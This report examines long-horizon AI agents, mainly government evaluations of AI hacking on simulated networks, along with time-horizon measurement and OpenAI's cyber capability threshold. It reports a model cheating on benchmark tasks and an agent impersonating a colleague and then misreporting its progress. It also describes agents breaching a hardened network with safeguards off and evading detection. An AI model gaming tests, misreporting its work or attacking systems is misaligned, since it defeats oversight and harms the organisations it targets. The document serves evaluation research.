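# Long-horizon AI agents in cyber operations, drug discovery and intelligence analysis: capability thresholds and evidence of acceleration

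## Long-horizon agents, capability thresholds and strategic balance

A long-horizon agent is an AI model that works in a loop with software tools and pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Most such agents are built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. A language model on its own answers a question and stops. If it is connected to a command line, a web browser or a database and receives the result of each action, it can work for hours on one job.

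Long-horizon agents could affect rivalry as well as productivity in three fields. Cyber operations involve breaking into computer systems and defending them. Drug discovery is the search for molecules that treat disease, followed by the long process of proving that they work. Intelligence analysis means judging what foreign governments and armed groups are doing, or will do next, from incomplete and sometimes deliberately false information. All three require long chains of skilled steps, and the people doing the work have rivals who may soon have the same tools. Whether agents change who is ahead depends on how reliably they perform over long tasks and on who else has them.

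### The agent loop

A model becomes an agent through the software around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested both people and models on tasks such as finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. This small job takes a human expert about nine minutes. An agent would do it roughly as follows.

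1. A person states the goal (make the simulation run) and the limits, such as which files the agent may change and how much text the model may read and write on one attempt, its token budget.
2. The model writes a plan: run the simulation, read the error message, trace the error to a file.
3. It splits the plan into subtasks small enough to act on. Some systems hand these to other copies of the model.
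4. The model writes a command, the harness executes it, and the output comes back to the model as new text.
5. The model checks the result. Did the simulation finish? Do the numbers make physical sense?
6. If the check fails, the model revises. It tries again, changes the plan, undoes an edit or asks a person for help. The loop then resumes until the model declares the job complete or the budget runs out.

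The last two steps are self-checking, in which the agent tests its intermediate results and corrects them or retries when a test fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed without such checks. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and it never copied anything. None of the actions was hard, but the agent never checked whether its message had gone to the right person.

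### Compounding errors

If an agent must get all $n$ steps of a task right, and gets each one right independently with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. A realistic value for $n$ is 32, the number of steps it takes to break through one of the simulated corporate networks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

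| Accuracy per step | Success on a 32-step task | Task length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | about 14 steps |
| 98% | 52% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | about 693 steps |

An agent that is right 98% of the time at each step therefore completes the task about half the time. If its checks catch and repair half of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99% and it succeeds about 72% of the time. The right-hand column comes from solving $p^n = 0.5$ for $n$. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage, which is why *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) warns against taking small gains on single steps as a sign that progress is stalling.

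All of this assumes that steps are independent, so that a mistake at step five does not change the odds at step six. That assumption does not hold for real agents. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, though harder tasks may explain part of the gap. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open models the same artificial task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the opening steps shared by both versions. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when more steps followed, largely because the longer version came with longer lists to search.

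It is less clear how far the simple formula misses, and in which direction. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), an analysis of 23,392 runs by ten models, reports a steeper decline than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B, for example, solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula gives 33%. Yet the average for all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5% over the same increase in length, where the formula gives roughly 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, treats independent compounding as a useful null model. It describes real runs as tending either to go fine or to derail catastrophically, with a trigger that researchers cannot yet predict reliably. The 52% and 72% figures are therefore useful as baselines but not as forecasts for any particular agent.

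Recovery matters under almost any assumption, though. In a toy model by Wang and colleagues, an agent makes an error on 3% of steps, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of recovering from an error, about six in ten do.

Their study of real failures suggests that current agents miss many chances to recover. They had Claude, an AI model, read 95 failed runs of six systems from start to finish. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often checking rescues a run.

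Checks are also more useful when they add new information, such as a failed test or an error message. An agent that reviews its reasoning using only the information it started with may repeat its mistake. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers planted faults in agents' tools. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents reported the problem 91% of the time. When it returned a wrong value that looked believable, they did so only 59% of the time.

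### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%. Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, because one step may be trivial and the next may take a week of thought.

Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure at METR, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of them and ran each AI agent about eight times per task. For each agent they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest:

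$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted parameters. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls linearly with the logarithm of $t$. When $t$ equals $h$, the right side is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is $h / 4^{1/\beta}$. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer.

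On this curve, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.86 would have an 80% chance of success on 12-minute tasks and a 20% chance on five-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, in line with the four- to six-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found. Which horizon matters depends on how serious a failure would be. An intruder who can try a thousand targets may accept a success rate far below 50%, while an analyst briefing a head of government needs one far above 80%.

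The same team estimates that the best models' 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. AISI, working from METR's later figures, estimates that 80% horizons have doubled about every four months since late 2024. People often misread these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are based on skilled people who are new to the project. When METR timed repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to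 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a constant chance of failure per minute of human time, and later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the same curve of success rate against task length can arise from a falling, constant or rising risk, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The curve alone therefore cannot show that an agent which survives the first hour of an operation is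 less likely to fail in the second.

### Thresholds, harms and the strategic balance

Many AI developers have promised to match their precautions to what their models can do. They usually do this with a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which a developer or government commits to act. The action might be stronger safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access) or a delayed release.

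Crossing a capability threshold shows what an AI system can do under test conditions. Harm also requires someone with access and a motive, safeguards that fail, and a vulnerable target. AISI warns that its measurements do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well the same abilities would work against defended, real-world systems.

The strategic balance is the relative advantage between rivals, whether they are attackers and defenders, two states, or organisations with and without access to a technology. Criminals who use an agent to shut down one hospital do serious harm without changing this balance. A state can shift it without hurting anyone if its analysts become better at reading a rival's intentions.

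Because the balance is relative, equal gains on both sides may leave it unchanged. In a made-up example, a software maker publishes a fix for a security flaw. Defenders need 30 days to install it, and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit machines that lack it, so attackers have a ten-day window. If AI halves both times, attackers still get there first, but their window shrinks to five days. If AI helps only the attackers, the window grows to 20 days. If it helps only the defenders, the window closes. Evidence that attackers have become faster is therefore not enough to judge the balance without also measuring the defenders' speed.

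Equal access seldom brings equal gains. Defenders may have to test a fix before installing it on a hospital's machines, and a drug company cannot hurry the patients in a trial. One side may also get a model months before the other. AISI expects that access to capabilities now under tight control may spread over time, so an early lead can fade. Large changes can also leave the balance between competitors the same. If every drug company halved its development time, their ranking might not change, but patients would benefit enormously.

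### Four grades of evidence

Claims about AI in these fields rest on evidence of very uneven strength. Four grades, from weakest to strongest, help to sort it.

| Grade | Cyber operations | Drug discovery | Intelligence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | The agent solves isolated hacking puzzles | The model predicts known properties of molecules | The model answers questions about past events |
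| Realistic exercise | The agent attacks or defends a simulated network | A laboratory makes and tests the molecules it proposes | The model forecasts open questions alongside people |
| Field use | Intruders or security teams use it on live systems | A company uses it in a real drug programme | An agency's analysts use it in daily work |
| Outcome in the world | Break-ins become more or less common or costly than they would otherwise be | An effective drug reaches patients sooner or more cheaply than it would otherwise | Leaders decide better, or face fewer surprises, than they would otherwise |

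The ranking reflects how directly each kind of evidence bears on the strategic question. Higher-ranked evidence is not always better, since a careful exercise can be more informative than a boastful anecdote from the field.

Test scores are easy to produce and repeat, but they can be unreliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not endorse any of these figures. The test was also near the limit of what it could measure, since only five of its 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more.

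Realistic exercises capture some of the length and messiness of real work, but they usually leave out the opponent. For instance, when AISI published its 2026 results, its simulated networks had no active defenders, and the agents started with a foothold inside.

Agents tend to perform worse in field use than on benchmarks. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert a general index of AI ability into METR's units,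 and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain after a large correction.

Even heavy use of AI in the field does not by itself show that it changes outcomes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who write more code and run more experiments with agents, but cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with those measures because research has other bottlenecks. Showing that AI changed an outcome also requires a purpose-built study that compares the result with what would have happened without it.

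### The speed of feedback

The three fields differ most in how long it takes to find out whether a piece of work was right. In cyber operations this often takes only minutes, because an agent can see whether a program crashes or a login works. It can make thousands of attempts and check every one. In drug discovery, a computer can score a molecule in moments, but the score is only a prediction of success and can be wrong. Laboratory tests take days or weeks and trials in people take years, so an agent mostly checks its work against these predictions.

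Analysts may never learn whether an intelligence judgement was right. Suppose an analyst warns of an invasion, the threatened country mobilises, and no invasion comes. The warning may have been wrong, or the mobilisation may have deterred the attack. Any documents that would settle the question are in a foreign archive. Forecasting questions with fixed dates give analysts some feedback, but only on the part of their work that can be put as such questions.

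This difference affects what the models learn as well as what they can check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in programming and mathematics because a computer can mark the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The article also describes an early look at such work in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for the relevant information, and both conditions are common in intelligence analysis.

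For these reasons, long-horizon agents are likely to improve fastest in cyber operations and to produce the earliest solid evidence of improvement there. In drug discovery, agents could become much better at design years before a trial confirms it. In intelligence analysis, there may be very little public evidence of whether agents have improved.

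## British government tests of AI hacking, from short tasks to a hardened network

Much of the best public evidence on AI hacking comes from AISI, which has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner tasks. The institute now relies on short tasks and cyber ranges. Short tasks each test one skill and produce a trend across many models, but they belong to the weakest of the four grades of evidence. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an agent must complete an attack from start to finish, so they count as realistic exercises.

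AI hacking ability has grown very fast on the short tasks, but AISI can no longer measure how fast because the newest models solve even the longest of them. More of the evidence now comes from the ranges, which are simulated networks. In the latest range, specialists tried to secure a company network properly, and two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed.

### The short-task suite

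In each short task, a model must find and exploit a security weakness in a small, self-contained computer system. Some tasks require reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code), and others involve websites. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty. The lowest suits someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the highest is for experts.

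AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate each model's 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and uses simple software around the model. Both choices lower the scores, but AISI accepts this because fixed conditions let it compare old models with new ones. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

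In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. A doubling time of $d$ months multiplies the horizon by $2^{12/d}$ each year:

$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8 \qquad\qquad 2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$$

In two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to a little over two hours at the slower of these rates and to about nine hours at the faster one. AISI does not offer either growth curve as a forecast.

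Fast growth since late 2024 is a fairly secure finding about this suite. AISI's estimate of the doubling time deserves some suspicion because it nearly halved in three months, and because AISI fits the curve only to the most capable models of each period, of which there are few. But when AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single release accounts for the result. The finding is less certain for hacking in general, since the tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires.

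### Why the suite ran out of room

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Both scored well above the trend, but AISI cannot tell how far, because only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it always solved the sixth once AISI lifted the cap.

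If a model never fails on long tasks, researchers can't determine its time horizon from the data. Perfect scores on tasks of up to 12 hours are about as consistent with a horizon of 200 hours as with one of 20.

Six perfect scores are also limited evidence of reliability. If the six tasks are a random sample of all hacking tasks of that length, a model able to solve only 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six, because $0.61^6 \approx 0.05$. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate on long tasks exceeds 80%, AISI would need the model to solve at least 14 of them without a failure. The lengths of the six tasks are also approximate, because AISI has few human timings for them.

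The longest tasks are not necessarily the hardest either. An earlier version of Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025, but 73% is still well short of perfect. The comparison is rough because AISI later tested a newer version on the long tasks, but it suggests that harder tasks, and not only longer ones, would have left more room for scores to rise.

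Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. However, two models near the top of a scale can score alike even if their abilities differ. The lack of a catastrophe reflects access as well as ability, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) points out that neither company had made its model's full cyber abilities available to everyone.

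### How much the token budget matters

The 2.5-million-token cap is low by the standards of recent work. Before Mythos Preview appeared, AISI had studied larger budgets with Irregular, a company that runs its own tests of AI models' cyber abilities. In that experiment, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a tool that condensed the attempt's history so that they could keep track of more of it. They solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Models from November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, whose performance tended to level off.

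Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so equal gains require exponentially more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about five and a half points. Gaining another 25 points at the same rate would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

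However, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI only about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular suggests judging such tests by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts at $10 each costs $200 per success. As the token limit increases, cost per success falls at first, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the agent has already gone wrong.

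A token cap can also make progress look slower than it is. If each new generation of models gains more from a large budget, a test that limits every model to 2.5 million tokens will understate the newest models' abilities most. AISI's doubling time is then more likely to be too long than too short, at least for an attacker who can afford the tokens.

### Other estimates of the same trend

Early estimates of AI agents' hacking horizon differed by a factor of ten. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that when researchers entered agents in a public hacking competition in March 2025, against thousands of human teams, the best agent finished in the top 10% of all teams. The agents' 50% horizon was about one hour, measured by the time a median participant needed. Three months later, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported that the best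 models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes across five benchmarks.

The results differ because Peters gave each model a single attempt and took human times from a different population, while the agents in the competition came from teams trying to win. The models had not become worse. A measured time horizon therefore depends heavily on the tasks, the people who set the human times and the effort put into the agent. The growth rate is more robust, as long as a study holds those things fixed. Peters found that the time horizon doubled about every five months.

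His work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, according to his comment on the project's funding page (Peters, in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*). Lyptus repeated the measurement with ten professional security practitioners and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the group estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours with 2 million tokens.

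When Lyptus raised the token budget to 10 million, the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the same gain would take about ten months of model progress. A gap this large between two published horizons could therefore come from different token budgets rather than better models.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
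| Peters, hacking, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI's reading of METR's software data, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

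The last row excludes Mythos Preview. When AISI includes that model, it estimates a doubling time of 4 months, or eightfold growth per year. METR's suite now also has too few long tasks.

These studies are not fully independent, because they share a method and test many of the same models. But they use different tasks and different human experts, and every estimate that covers only the period since 2024 implies that horizons have grown at least fourfold a year, apart from AISI's superseded figure of November 2025. The evidence for rapid progress on self-contained tasks is strong, but the horizons don't measure whether a model can string dozens of such tasks together on a network it has never seen.

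### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built its ranges to answer that question. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first survey to full control. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

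The compounding formula gives a rough check on these figures. A 30% success rate over 32 steps implies about 96.3% accuracy per step. If every run ended at its first failure, an agent that accurate would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Ten runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but a higher average would result if the later steps were harder than the early ones, because runs would tend to get well into the network before stalling.

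AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That implies 98.4% accuracy per step, with an error rate less than half the earlier version's. But the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much 37% of the time.

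The stronger sign of improvement came from Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the attack. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure was weak evidence about how well it can attack industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's lesson for testers is that a model's abilities can jump between versions without a new release.

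Rivals caught up faster than Anthropic expected. When it announced Mythos Preview, the company expected others to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Within a month, Axios reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, which AISI later gave as 3 of 10. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

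Both ranges were easy targets in important respects because they contained planted weaknesses, lacked common defensive tools and imposed no penalty when an agent did something that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

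### Zero Energy, a network without a planted route

AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to try to find out. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, helped review its security architecture.

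The resulting network was much closer to a hardened target, a system with strong, current security measures. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), it had separate corporate, management and research domains. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and automated protection ran on the machines. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research domain, starting without login credentials for the company's network. AISI gave them no guidance beyond the objective.

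The largest change from the earlier ranges was that AISI planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy. In The Last Ones, the designers had planted a chain of weaknesses, so they knew a solution existed and roughly what it was. An agent could succeed by recognising familiar flaws and exploiting them in the right order. The designers tried to leave no way through Zero Energy, so an agent could succeed only by finding a weakness that they and their reviewers had missed.

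This makes a success more informative but a failure harder to interpret, because a model that makes no progress may lack skill, or the network may have no usable flaw. Without a planted route, AISI has no list of steps for awarding partial credit and cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The figures for time and cost come from Zorz.

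| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A fair comparison with people would need the time that human attackers take to break into Zero Energy. Some coverage instead used the five months that people had spent on the range, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building one.

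AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI also reported that both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is a demanding form of self-checking, because an agent investigating an unknown flaw has no familiar pattern to follow and has to learn from each failed experiment.

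Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's own set of short challenges. On simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. A small gap on short tests can become a large one on a long test, as compounding errors would suggest. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

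The Zero Energy runs also far exceeded the short-task suite's token cap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the cap. At the same price per token, even the $50 run would have used more than 20 million. AISI would probably not have detected this ability under the conditions it uses to plot its long-term trend.

Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were $p$, the probability of 12 straight successes would be $p^{12}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

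$$p^{12} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs gives 76%. Solve rates therefore don't distinguish the two models, but GPT-6 Astra took about 2.8 times as long and cost about 2.6 times as much.

The 78% figure applies only to this network in this configuration. The model attacked the same network in all 12 runs, so a flaw it could find in one run was also there in the other 11. A chief of security would rather know what share of hardened networks the model could break into, but AISI has a sample of only one. One success in one trial puts the lower bound for that share at 5%.

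### What Zero Energy left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. The results are still useful for measuring what the models can do, which is why AISI could treat them as support for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating of both models.

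An error in the range's router also gave the agents an unintended advantage by letting them reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking through the outer defences. They still had no credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy therefore tested whether agents could move through a hardened network and take control of it, but largely not whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test these abilities separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

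The hardening was incomplete. AISI turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation. The machines' latest security updates were also from before September 2026, although Constantin dates the GPT-6.2 Astra tests to 10–13 November. A careful company would have installed at least some of the missing fixes by then.

These gaps may help explain why two testers reached apparently conflicting results. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could break into a hardened network, while Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A network can follow most good security practice and still fall short of the strictest standard. The results would be consistent if the model could break into networks like that but not into ones that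 meet the strictest standard. Nobody has yet tested this by running the same model on a series of targets that differ only in how well they are secured.

The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. Thesis9 notes that a smaller network offers an attacker fewer ways in but also takes less effort to explore. Most organisations now rely on cloud companies to check who is logging in and to run some of their security tools, so a network entirely on its owner's premises is unusual.

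AISI also had AI agents and human specialists probe its own cloud research platform. Both found a subtle configuration error that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. One model found the complete attack for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI has since fixed the error. But when AISI used models to analyse the platform's source code, its most experienced engineers had to pick out the important reports from many unimportant ones, which became the most time-consuming part of the work for people.

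Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, so they could not look anything up, and no human expert guided them. AISI thinks that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could each improve the results, so it calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' ability on this network, but it is less apt as a prediction about real companies, because the largest omission from the test was a team defending the network, which would lower the success rate.

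### Tests with active defenders

Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system watched for intrusions and responded to them, so an agent didn't have to hide its activity from defenders. In a real company, a single suspicious action might lead someone to cut off a machine or reset every password, forcing the attacker to start again. The test therefore doesn't show whether either Astra model could avoid detection, keep its access for long or do serious damage on a live network.

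In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful assessments now probably need to include defenders, because models have outgrown simpler settings. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A score of 60% against a weak team might be less impressive than 20% against a strong one, so testers would need some way to rate both sides, like the ratings used in chess.

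The available evidence suggests that stealth has lagged behind other skills. In March 2026, before Mythos Preview, the NCSC judged that attacks by models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes this as a useful short-term advantage for defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested agents in networks with defensive software on the machines. Some agents got past that software, but they were far from reliable over a whole attack, their results varied widely from run to run, and they left warning signs that a defender could notice.

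The Astra models are newer and more capable than the agents in that study, so its findings on reliability may already be out of date. The newer models may still be weak at stealth, though. In Irregular's short challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for avoiding detection was 52%, up from 51%. Short tests can miss real gains, as the results for network attacks showed, but these scores provide no evidence that stealth is improving as fast as other skills.

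The most direct result comes from Alias Robotics, which develops AI tools for cyber defence and so has an interest in the outcome. The company tested AI attackers against an automated defender that changed the network's settings during the attack. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup, and that the defender stopped every attack in several military-style configurations. The wide range is more informative than the perfect scores, because it shows that an active defence can help greatly but still let through more than half of attacks in some setups.

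AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but it has not yet published results from one. Speed will matter as much as stealth in such a test. An attack that began at 5 p.m. would end before 8:30 the next morning at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, and would last most of two days at GPT-6 Astra's. A security team working around the clock would have hours to notice either attack, but a company that checks its alerts only during office hours could miss the faster one entirely.

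## OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity three months before AISI published its results from Zero Energy. Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, and Astra was the first model to reach it. The rating is the clearest public example of a capability threshold in use, because OpenAI published the threshold's definition, much of the evidence and the dates of its decisions.

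The rating was probably justified. Astra found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploited them with very little human help. There is less evidence that it could do this in "many" such systems, as OpenAI's definition requires. OpenAI and its outside testers may also define "hardened" differently.

### The definition of Critical

The scale comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's plan for handling AI abilities that could cause severe harm. The first version, from December 2023, had four levels. The second kept only High and Critical, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on LessWrong.

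A model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that real attackers could use. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and that the company would plan for each new model as if it could reach High. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

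OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, lists two conditions, either of which is enough for a Critical rating.

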